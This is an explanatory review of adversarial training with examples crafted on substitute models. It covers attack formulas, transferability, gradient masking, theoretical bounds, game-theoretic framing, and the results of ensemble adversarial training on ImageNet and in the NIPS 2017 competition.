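# Adversarial training with examples transferred from substitute models, and when robustness stops improving

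## Adversarial examples, substitute models and retraining

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The defender takes inputs that have been altered to cause mistakes, labels them correctly, and trains the model on them. The defender can create these inputs using other models, called substitute (or surrogate, or source) models, because an input that fools one image classifier often fools another trained by different people on different data. The model being protected is called the target model. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though it now extends to deepfake detectors, malware detectors and language models. Each extra substitute and each extra batch of examples takes computing time, and at some point robustness stops improving.

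### How small changes flip a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation limit, ε (epsilon), caps the size of the change. In most of the studies below, no coordinate of the input may change by more than ε. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers commonly set ε to 8/255 or 16/255, which is 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

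A linear classifier shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 100 input coordinates by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. An input that scores +0.6 is therefore a yes. An attacker with ε = 0.1 lowers each coordinate with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each one with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes only 0.01 off the score, but all 100 together lower it by 1.0 to −0.4, which flips the answer. With ten coordinates, the same attack would lower the score by only 0.1 and leave the answer unchanged. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so noise does far less damage.

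Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, generalized the argument. If the weights have average size m and the input has n coordinates, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. Their logistic regression, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are nearly linear around any given input. This claim has less support, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significantly more non-linearity along the direction of attack than along random directions.

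The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues built on the linear picture works all the same. It is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to lower; θ denotes the model's parameters and y the correct label. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises for each coordinate. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves every coordinate the full distance ε in that direction. This requires a single gradient computation.

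Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is α, and Π clips any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the limit; without the random start, the procedure is usually called iterated FGSM. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

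Against a linear model, PGD's extra steps make it no more effective than FGSM. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, attacked classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Both attacks had a success rate of 14.33% against logistic regression at ε = 0.3. Against a small neural network, FGSM's rate was 18.58% and PGD's was 18.64%. Large image models behave differently, as the figures below show. The study also shows that an attack's stated limit can be larger than the change it can actually make. The PGD used in training took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, so it could never move a coordinate by more than 0.1, even though the nominal limit was 0.3.

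### Attacks that carry over

Both formulas require the model's parameters. An attack with access to them is white-box, and an attack without access is black-box. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) divides black-box attackers into those who can query the target model, by sending it inputs and observing its outputs, and those who cannot. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who make no queries. Both kinds of black-box attacker can use transfer, which means crafting adversarial examples on a substitute model with known parameters and then sending them to the target.

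Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a relatively large fraction of adversarial examples also fooled networks with different numbers of layers or different initial weights, and even networks trained on entirely separate images. This happens partly because models trained for the same task learn similar things. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s, so the same alteration hurts both. Adversarial examples also often transfer between quite different techniques, such as support vector machines and decision trees.

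How often adversarial examples transfer varies widely with the attack, so a defender has to choose the attack as carefully as the substitute. In a recent benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, crafted examples on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ε = 16/255. Iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time but seven other undefended models only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. One-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but transferred better to all seven. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen a similar pattern and suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the parameters of the model they run on. Attacks designed for transfer largely avoid this problem. One of them, GRA, fooled the same seven models 46.3% to 84.6% of the time in the 2026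 benchmark.

The transfer rate is the share of examples crafted on a substitute that the target misclassifies, but researchers disagree about which examples to count. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio calculated it both ways for two copies of one network that differed only in their random initialization and the order of their training data. For one iterated attack, the rate was 13% when they counted only images that the substitute had classified correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, and 32% when they counted every altered image. The higher figure includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway, and such networks misclassified about 22% of clean images. Researchers also calculate attack success rates differently. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial examples, while Rivas and Frank divide by the number of inputs that the model first classified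 correctly.

### Two ways to get a substitute

The easy way to get a substitute model is to take a public model that performs the same task, or to train one on similar data. Goodfellow points out that whether adversarial examples transfer to the target model then depends partly on luck.

The other way is to train a substitute on labels from the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this method against a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service that returned only labels. They first sent the service 150 images of handwritten digits and trained their own network on the labels it returned. They then made a variant of every image by changing its pixel values in the directions to which the substitute's output was most sensitive, had the service label the variants, and trained again on the enlarged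 set. After six rounds, they ran FGSM on the substitute with ε = 0.3, and the MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images.

The substitute classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.97% for the target. A second substitute, whose training set was expanded from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00%, but its adversarial examples still transferred at a rate of 78.72%. On traffic signs, examples from the least accurate of three substitutes transferred about as well as those from the other two, or better. Transfer depends on how closely the substitute's decision boundaries match the target's, and task accuracy is a weak guide to that. Papernot and colleagues had to limit their queries to avoid detection and fees, but a defender owns the target and can label as many inputs as the computing budget allows.

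### The retraining loop

A defender could also craft examples directly against the target, afresh at every training step, which is online adversarial training. Substitutes have attractions of their own. The defender can compute the examples once and reuse them, and they resemble what a black-box attacker would send. They also stay equally strong if the target develops gradient masking, in which its gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist. With substitutes, the work runs in a loop:

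1. Collect candidate substitutes, and set some aside as held-out substitutes that serve only for testing.
2. Rank the remaining candidates by a score that estimates how well their examples will fool the target.
3. Craft adversarial examples on the best candidates, starting from training inputs and keeping the correct labels.
4. Retrain the target on a mix of clean and adversarial data.
5. Test the target again, then either stop or go back to the first step.

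For the retraining step, Goodfellow and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y)$$

This α is a weight, unrelated to PGD's step size, and they set it to 0.5. They crafted the adversarial examples on the current version of the target. In their experiment on handwritten digits, this online training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A defender with substitutes computes the examples from a substitute's gradient instead and changes nothing else.

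Networks are tested for clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy under a particular attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained a large image classifier on one-step examples. Its accuracy under a one-step attack with ε = 16/255 was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinarily trained network, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. An iterated attack with the same ε reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 1.5%. Transfer attacks tend to reduce accuracy less than white-box attacks do. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, had 64% accuracy under transfer and 46% under white-box PGD.

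White-box testing is especially important when a network is trained on static adversarial examples, which are crafted once on fixed models. Rivas and Frank trained a small neural network on clean records plus ten PGD copies crafted on one frozen model. Its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) was 78.61% on clean data. Fresh attacks against the retrained network at ε = 0.3 cut that to 4.45%, compared with 74.20% under attack for a network with online training and 62.75% for one with no adversarial training. The size of the drop may be specific to this experiment, because the static examples came from a single model and the static figures are averages reported without per-run values.

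### Four quantities that can stop helping

"More adversarial data" can mean any of four things:

| Quantity | What the defender increases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of substitutes | Models on which to craft examples | Four models, up from two |
| Adversarial copies per input | Altered versions of the same training input | Ten versions of one photograph |
| Distinct underlying inputs | Different clean inputs to start from | A million photographs, up from 50,000 |
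| Adversarial share | Fraction of the training mix that is adversarial | 16 examples in a batch of 32 |

Adding substitute models can easily change several quantities at once. Suppose a training set contains 50,000 clean images and one adversarial example per image from each of two substitutes. Adding two more substitutes doubles the adversarial examples from 100,000 to 200,000. It also doubles the number of adversarial copies per image and raises the adversarial share of the training set from two thirds to four fifths, while the number of distinct images stays the same. If robustness then levels off, the experiment can't show which quantity is limiting it. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) avoided part of the problem by keeping half of every batch adversarial and randomly choosing which model supplied the examples for each batch.

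Few studies vary only the number of substitute models. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that retraining on examples from several substitutes and several attacks left some detectors more vulnerable to particular attacks, and suggests that too many of both can harm training. The experiment does not separate the effect of the substitutes from that of the attacks.

The evidence is mixed on whether robustness stops improving as more altered copies of each input are added. *Constant Random Perturbations Provide Adversarial Robustness with Minimal Effect on Accuracy* (2021) used fixed random alterations in place of adversarial ones. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, accuracy under attack was still rising at twenty alterations per image, where it reached 80.32%. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) worked with text and used a generator to imitate adversarial examples written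 by people. Robustness improved up to 50 generated examples for every real one, then declined, possibly because the extra examples brought more wrong labels or because the model overfitted to the generator's style.

New inputs can help where further copies would not, but only some kinds do. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that adversarial training on a million generated images beat training on the 50,000 originals of CIFAR-10, and that a mix of three originals to seven generated images worked best. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves for a linear model that adding more hard training inputs, whose useful signal is weaker than ε, lowers robust accuracy. Clean accuracy on hard test inputs rises at the same time, so a defender who tracked only that measure would not notice the drop in robust accuracy.

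The clearest turning points in robustness come from increasing the share of adversarial examples in the training data. With 4 adversarial images in each batch of 32, the classifier of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had 65.8% accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 16/255. This rose to 75.4% with 16 adversarial images but only to 75.8% with all 32, while clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.6% and then 76.3%. A small language model reached its limit at a much lower share. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) tested five mixes on a model with 14 million parameters. The best mix, with 20% adversarial data, raised the share of exactly correct answers to adversarial questions from about 54% to 66.57%. With 30% adversarial data the score was 50.90%, worse than with no adversarial training, and with 50% it was 45.62%. The proposed explanation is that such a small model lacks the capacity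 to learn both clean and adversarial data.

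## What theory says about training on other models' adversarial examples

Adversarial training combines two tasks: finding the worst change to each input and adjusting the model to withstand it. Mądry and colleagues wrote both into one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, a search for the change δ within ε that raises the loss most for given parameters θ. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts θ to lower that worst-case loss on average over the data. If this average worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no allowed change makes the model misclassify an input, however the attacker finds it. Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it with many gradient steps and FGSM with one. A defender with substitute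 models approximates it with changes computed for those models rather than the one being trained.

### How one-step training can spoil the attack

With FGSM as the attack, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(\theta,\ x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\ y\big)\right]$$

Here θ determines both how well the model classifies the adversarial example and, through the gradient, which example the model is trained on. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough model can therefore minimize this loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no change within ε produces a high loss. Or its gradient can become a poor predictor of the loss further from the input, so that FGSM produces harmless examples even though other changes within ε still produce a high loss. They called this second outcome a degenerate minimum.

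For example, suppose that raising one pixel by ε gives a loss of 3 and lowering it by ε gives a loss of 0.1. If the loss rises steadily from the lowered pixel value to the raised one, FGSM raises the pixel, and training has to reduce the loss of 3. But if training instead bends the loss slightly around the pixel's original value, so that the slope there reverses, FGSM lowers the pixel. The training loss drops from 3 to 0.1, but an attacker who raises the pixel still gets a loss of 3.

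This is gradient masking, and Tramèr and colleagues measured it in Inception v3, a large image classifier. They compared an ordinary version with the one that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on one-step examples. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the retrained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger after retraining, so the loss had not simply become flat. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient escaped the distorted region and raised the retrained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. One-step examples crafted on the retrained network were also weaker against undefended networks, because training had made the attack itself worse.

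Researchers now call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data, though it still resisted FGSM. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so a weak test would have missed the problem.

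Pan also moved the network's weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77%. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss. This adds to Tramèr and colleagues' account by showing that a model can move to the degenerate solution even when doing so does not lower the training loss. Because the loss is about the same at both ends, it does not push the weights back towards the robust ones.

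The collapse is avoidable. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attribute it to attacks that always move the input by the same large distance, because the loss surface can then bend around the exact points the attack reaches. One collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, still had high accuracy under FGSM at 6/255 but far lower at 2/255. Their method varies the step size and the starting point, and consistently prevented the collapse in their experiments. A random start alone is less dependable. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on one-step examples with random starts. It was over 90% accurate against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

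### Why fixed examples close off this route

If the adversarial examples come from a substitute with fixed parameters φ, the objective changes in one place:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(\theta,\ x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\phi,x,y)),\ y\big)\right]$$

Now θ appears only once. Distorting the target's gradient no longer changes the example the target has to classify, so training can lower the loss only by making the target classify that example better. Tramèr and colleagues call this decoupling and consider it the main benefit of using other models, more important than the variety those models add.

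Their own training scheme was only partly decoupled, because the target supplied some of the adversarial examples. Gradient masking weakened as the target's share fell. The one-step attack reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss when the target supplied a third of the examples, and 18% when it supplied a quarter. The second figure is close to the ordinary network's 19%, but that run also used an additional substitute.

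A substitute's examples can underestimate the target's worst-case loss but never overestimate it, because the target's loss on any one example within ε is at most its loss on the worst one. A target can therefore classify every static example correctly and remain vulnerable to others, as happened with the small network that Rivas and Frank trained on static examples. At most, a defender can expect robustness against attackers whose examples resemble those in the training data.

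### A bound on the error against a future attacker

Tramèr and colleagues made this expectation precise with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one distribution of data and face another. Each combination of a substitute and an attack defines a distribution $A_i$: draw a labelled image, alter it and keep the label. A future attacker defines another distribution, $A^*$. The defender trains on N examples, the same number from each of k distributions. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, every model h in a class H (for instance, all networks with a given architecture) satisfies

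$$\left|\hat R(h) - R^*(h)\right| \le \text{disc}_H + 2R_N(H) + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the gap between the model's average loss on the training examples, $\hat R$, and its expected loss on the future attacker's examples, $R^*$. $R_N(H)$, on the right, is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models in the class can fit random labels. The last term accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative. Both of these terms shrink towards zero as N grows.

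The remaining term is the discrepancy distance, which Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced. Tramèr and colleagues average it over the training distributions:

$$\text{disc}_H = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\left|\Pr_{A_i}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)] - \Pr_{A^*}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)]\right|$$

In the formula, the distance between a training distribution and the future attacker's examples is the largest change in any two models' rate of agreement from one to the other. If two models agree on 90% of a substitute's examples but only 60% of the attacker's, the distance is at least 0.3. If the average distance is 0.2 and the other terms are negligible, a model with a 5% error rate on the training examples has an error rate of at most 25% against the future attacker.

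The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that the training examples are independent draws. For simplicity, it leaves out clean examples and examples crafted on the target, though Tramèr and colleagues say that including them is easy. Less obviously, it also assumes that the same rule gives the correct label in both distributions. Tramèr and colleagues derive the bound from *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Zhang and Ye, 2013), which uses a different distance that compares losses on labelled data. Zhang and colleagues show that this distance is at most the discrepancy plus a term for any difference in how the two distributions assign labels, and that term disappears only if the labelling rule is the same. This assumption is reasonable when ε is too small to change what an image shows, but it fails if an attacker can turn a 3 into an 8.

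Tramèr and colleagues say informally that the bound covers attackers who are not "much stronger", on average, than the training attacks, but the formula requires the future attack to be similar to the training attacks. They explain this requirement by saying that if the training attacks harm one model much more than another, the future attack should do the same. A weak attack that exploits entirely different features could still be far from the training distributions.

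The requirement is also very strict for deep networks, because it covers every pair of models in the class, including pairs that no training run would produce. If the class is flexible enough, it contains two networks that agree on all the substitutes' examples and disagree on all the attacker's. The discrepancy is then 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. So the theorem shows what the error depends on, but it is unlikely to give a defender a useful bound on that error.

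The discrepancy is also hard to estimate because nobody has a sample of a future attacker's examples. Mansour and colleagues proved that samples from both distributions are enough if the class of models is simple enough, and the samples don't need labels. The distance that Zhang and colleagues use does need labels from the test distribution, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls their bound "quite uninformative in practice" for this reason. Needing labels isn't a problem with adversarial examples, since an altered image keeps its original label. Examples from held-out substitutes are the practical replacement for the attacker's examples, but they are useful only to the extent that they resemble them.

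### Attackers outside the guarantee

Tramèr and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training procedure and can train similar models, but doesn't know the target's parameters and can't query it. A white-box attacker uses the trained target to compute changes to inputs, and these changes need not resemble anything in the training data. An attacker who can query the target and see its confidence scores can estimate the gradient and do much the same. Returning only labels blocks that method, but the attacker can still train a substitute on those labels, as Papernot and colleagues did.

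The theorem does not require the future attacker to stay within ε, but in practice a new kind of change can defeat a model that was robust to the old kind. Tramèr and colleagues tested two digit classifiers that resist changes up to ε = 0.3. One was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was an ordinary network that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees alone caused less than 5% error, but rotation followed by iterated FGSM cut the accuracy of both to 65%. Also flipping five random pixels per image brought it below 50%. Neither defense trained on examples from substitutes, but such examples would not help if none of them were rotated.

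### A game between attacker and defender

The bound assumes a fixed attacker, but *PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) models a zero-sum game in which the attacker picks a public model as the substitute and an attack algorithm to run on it. The attacker can't train a new substitute or run attacks that rely on many queries. The defender picks the model that classifies the resulting examples and tries to maximize its accuracy on them, while the attacker tries to minimize it.

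Sitawarin and colleagues describe a "simple game" in which the defender trains a specialist model for each attack and then chooses among them. They used four public models and one algorithm, PGD, which gives four attacks and four specialists. Each specialist is good against its own attack, but the defender doesn't know which attack it will face.

The defender usually does best by picking a specialist at random with well-chosen probabilities. Suppose there are two specialists, each 95% accurate against its own attack and 51% accurate against the other. If the defender always uses the same specialist, the attacker chooses the other attack and accuracy is 51%. If the defender flips a coin, accuracy is 73% whatever the attacker does. In the real game with four specialists, the best probabilities also give 73.0%.

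In the complex game, the defender can choose any parameters for a single network. Sitawarin and colleagues trained one on clean images and all four attacks, with equal weight on each attack:

| Defender's choice | Accuracy against the four attacks |
|---|---|
| Best random choice among four specialists | 73.0% at equilibrium |
| One network trained on all four attacks | 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% |

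An attacker who knows about the single network will choose the attack that lowers its accuracy most, to 90.4%. This is still 17.4 points higher than the 73.0% from choosing randomly among specialists, because one network can learn to handle all four attacks, while a randomly chosen specialist may not match the attack. However, the network was trained on these four attacks, and a white-box attack reduces the accuracy of networks trained this way to 0%.

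### Why the minimax theorem covers only one of the games

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the simple game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. If R is the table of accuracies, and p and q are the defender's and attacker's probabilities, then

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\ p^{\top}Rq = \min_{q}\max_{p}\ p^{\top}Rq$$

In other words, neither player loses anything by announcing their probabilities first. The theorem applies because each side has finitely many options and the payoff is linear in each side's probabilities, since the overall accuracy is a weighted average of the 16 entries in the table.

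The complex game lacks this linearity. The defender now chooses a network's parameters, and averaging two networks' parameters does not average their accuracies. Training on a mixture of attacks doesn't average the specialists' accuracies either. If it did, the jointly trained network could not have exceeded 73.0% accuracy against every attack. Sitawarin and colleagues note that an equilibrium may still exist but that nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Restricting the attacker to a finite list of mixtures would guarantee an equilibrium, but the number of mixtures grows exponentially with the number of attacks. With four attacks and probabilities in steps of 0.1, the defender would already have to train 286 networks, one for each mixture.

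Other minimax theorems cover more complicated games, but they require conditions that a single neural network does not meet. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves one for convex classes of models, where averaging the outputs of two models gives another model in the class. Linear classifiers with fixed features form such a class, but networks with a fixed architecture don't, because averaging two of them generally takes a larger network. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) avoids this condition by letting the defender choose at random among whole networks.

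Meunier and colleagues give a small example in which choosing a classifier at random lowers the error rate under attack. Half the data points lie at 0 on a line and belong to class A. The rest belong to class B and are split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One assigns class B only to points left of −0.5, and the other only to points right of +0.5. If the defender commits to either classifier, the attacker can get every point misclassified. If the defender chooses between them by coin flip, the attacker has to guess which way to move the class A points, and the error rate drops to 75%.

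The attacker's best strategy is then to flip a coin for each class A point as well. This produces the hardest possible fixed set of adversarial examples for these two classifiers, and both have a 75% error rate on it. But either classifier used alone has a 100% error rate against an attacker who knows which one it is, so even an ideal set of static examples can fail to identify a robust model.

### What this implies for saturation

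A fixed set of substitutes and attacks produces a fixed distribution of adversarial examples. Drawing more examples from it shrinks the complexity and sampling terms in the bound but leaves the discrepancy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues proved a matching result for their own distance measure. Even with unlimited samples, their bound on the gap falls only to the distance between the training and test distributions.

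Suppose the discrepancy is 0.2 and the other terms add up to 0.1 for 50,000 examples. If those terms are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, four times as much data lowers the total from 0.3 to 0.25, and 16 times as much lowers it to 0.225, but no amount of data lowers it below 0.2. Extra adversarial copies of the same images lower the total by less than this, because the copies are not independent draws.

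Adding a substitute can lower or raise the discrepancy. If two substitutes are at distances of 0.1 and 0.3 from the future attacker, the average is 0.2. Adding a third at a distance of 0.05 lowers the average to 0.15, while adding one at 0.5 raises it to 0.3. A higher average raises the bound but not necessarily the actual error, and the average can overstate the discrepancy. For example, if the future attacker takes half of its examples from each of two training substitutes, the combined training set matches the attack exactly, yet the average distance is still above zero. A new substitute helps if it brings the combined training set closer to the examples that future attackers will send, which a near-copy of an existing substitute hardly does.

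When robust accuracy levels off, the defender can look for the cause by measuring the error rate on three sets of examples. A high error rate on the training examples means that the network has not learned them, perhaps because it is too small. If that rate is low but the rate on new examples from the same substitutes is high, more data from those substitutes may help. If only the rate on examples from held-out substitutes is high, the cause is the distance between their distribution and the training distribution, and the defender needs different substitutes or attacks.

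## First large experiments: ensemble adversarial training and its successors

In theory, fixed substitutes help mainly because the target can no longer weaken the attack it trains on. Tramèr and colleagues tested this method, which they called ensemble adversarial training, in 2017 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their networks did well in a public competition that year, and researchers still attack them, so the defense has an unusually long test record.

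### The 2017 ImageNet experiment

Tramèr and colleagues trained two architectures, Inception v3 and the larger Inception ResNet v2. One Inception v3 target had two fixed substitutes, an undefended Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2. A second Inception v3 target had the same two plus an undefended Inception ResNet v2. The Inception ResNet v2 target had two substitutes, an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2.

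For each batch of 16 images, they picked a source model at random, either one of the substitutes or the target in its current state. They then replaced half of the batch with adversarial examples crafted on that source. The attack was a one-step variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards $y_{LL}$, the label that the source model considers least likely:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\phi, x, y_{LL})\right)$$

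Here φ denotes the parameters of the source model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had found this variant the most effective for adversarial training on ImageNet.

If the defender computes the gradients of two substitutes in advance, only about one batch in three needs a fresh attack on the target. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory, which forced them to cut the batch size from 32 to 16. Their Inception v3 targets converged after 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the earlier network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on its own adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the slower convergence to the smaller batches and the harder examples.

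They held out three substitutes for testing: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks on each substitute and on all three combined, which gave 20 sets of adversarial examples. The last column below shows the highest of the 20 error rates, measured on 10,000 test images with ε = 16/256.

| Target and its training | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transfer error |
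|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own examples only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two substitutes | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three substitutes | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, own examples only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two substitutes | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

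Ordinary one-step adversarial training cut Inception v3's worst transfer error from 51.2% to 40.8%, and adding examples from two fixed substitute models cut it to 34.0%. A third substitute lowered it by only another 0.6 points, which may be noise, and raised the error on clean images by 0.6 points.

The test was fairly mild. The held-out networks came from the same two families as the substitutes, Inception and ResNet. The most damaging attack was plain FGSM, which closely resembles the training attack. Iterated attacks did less damage because they transferred poorly. Combining all three held-out networks did not produce a stronger attack than using them one at a time.

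Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether the targets had become more robust or merely harder to attack using gradients. For each of 500 correctly classified images, they used the network's gradient to search for up to 100 mutually perpendicular changes that each fooled it. The undefended Inception v3 had more than 50 such changes for 30% of the images. In the version trained only on its own adversarial examples, at ε of 10/256 or more, about 80% of the images had none but most of the rest had at least 90, a pattern that fits gradient masking. In the version trained with two substitutes, only a small fraction of images had many such changes.

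### Was it decoupling or variety?

Tramèr and colleagues credited most of the gain to decoupling the attack from the target, rather than to more varied examples. Their evidence was that adding a third substitute made the examples more varied but barely lowered the transfer error. It also raised the white-box one-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%, because the target was trained on fewer of its own examples.

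Part of that rise may be a good sign. In the network trained only on its own examples, a white-box one-step attack did less damage than a transferred one (26.6% against 40.8%), which makes sense only if the network's gradient is misleading. With three substitutes, the white-box attack did more damage than the transferred one, as expected (43.3% against 33.4%).

Still, the ImageNet results don't separate the two effects. The biggest gain, from 40.8% to 34.0%, came from adding two substitutes with different architectures, so both decoupling and variety changed. A smaller experiment on handwritten digits gives a better comparison. For each of four architectures, Tramèr and colleagues trained one target with a single substitute of the same architecture, which adds decoupling but little variety, and another with three substitutes of different architectures. They attacked every target with examples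 crafted on freshly trained networks of all four types at ε = 0.3. The table gives the average error over 12 such attacks:

| Architecture | Own examples only | One similar substitute | Three varied substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| C, convolutional | 18.7% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| D, fully connected | 23.5% | 28.0% | 15.6% |

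The single substitute gave A and C about three quarters of their total improvement, which supports the decoupling account. B had little to gain because input dropout (randomly deleting pixels during training) had already limited the gradient masking. D contradicts the general claim, because one similar substitute made it worse while three varied ones cut its error by about a third. Tramèr and colleagues describe D as nearly linear and therefore less prone to masking, so there was less masking for decoupling to reduce. It seems a defender should expect most of the improvement to come from the first substitute if the target masks its gradients, and should otherwise look for varied substitutes.

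### White-box attacks and the NIPS 2017 competition

None of this protects a target whose parameters the attacker knows. Under iterated or random-start white-box attacks, the ensemble-trained networks had about the same error rates as the Inception v3 trained only on its own adversarial examples, which misclassified 58.3% of images after two gradient steps. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 with DeepFool, an iterated attack that searches for a small change that moves an image across the decision boundary. Accuracy fell to 1.84%, even though the attacker had only partial knowledge of the system.

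Kurakin and colleagues describe a competition on adversarial examples held at NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attack programs and defended classifiers, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. Attacks could not query the defenses. The organizers collected new photographs in ImageNet's categories, and for each batch of 100 they drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

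In the first development round, the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defenses with 95.3%, ahead of 89.9% for the runner-up. Its accuracy on the clean images was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, so that anyone could compute its gradients. In the final round, with 156 attacks and 107 defenses, the released network served as a baseline:

| Final-round defense | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
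|---|---|---|---|
| Learned denoiser (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the released network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the released network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The released network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

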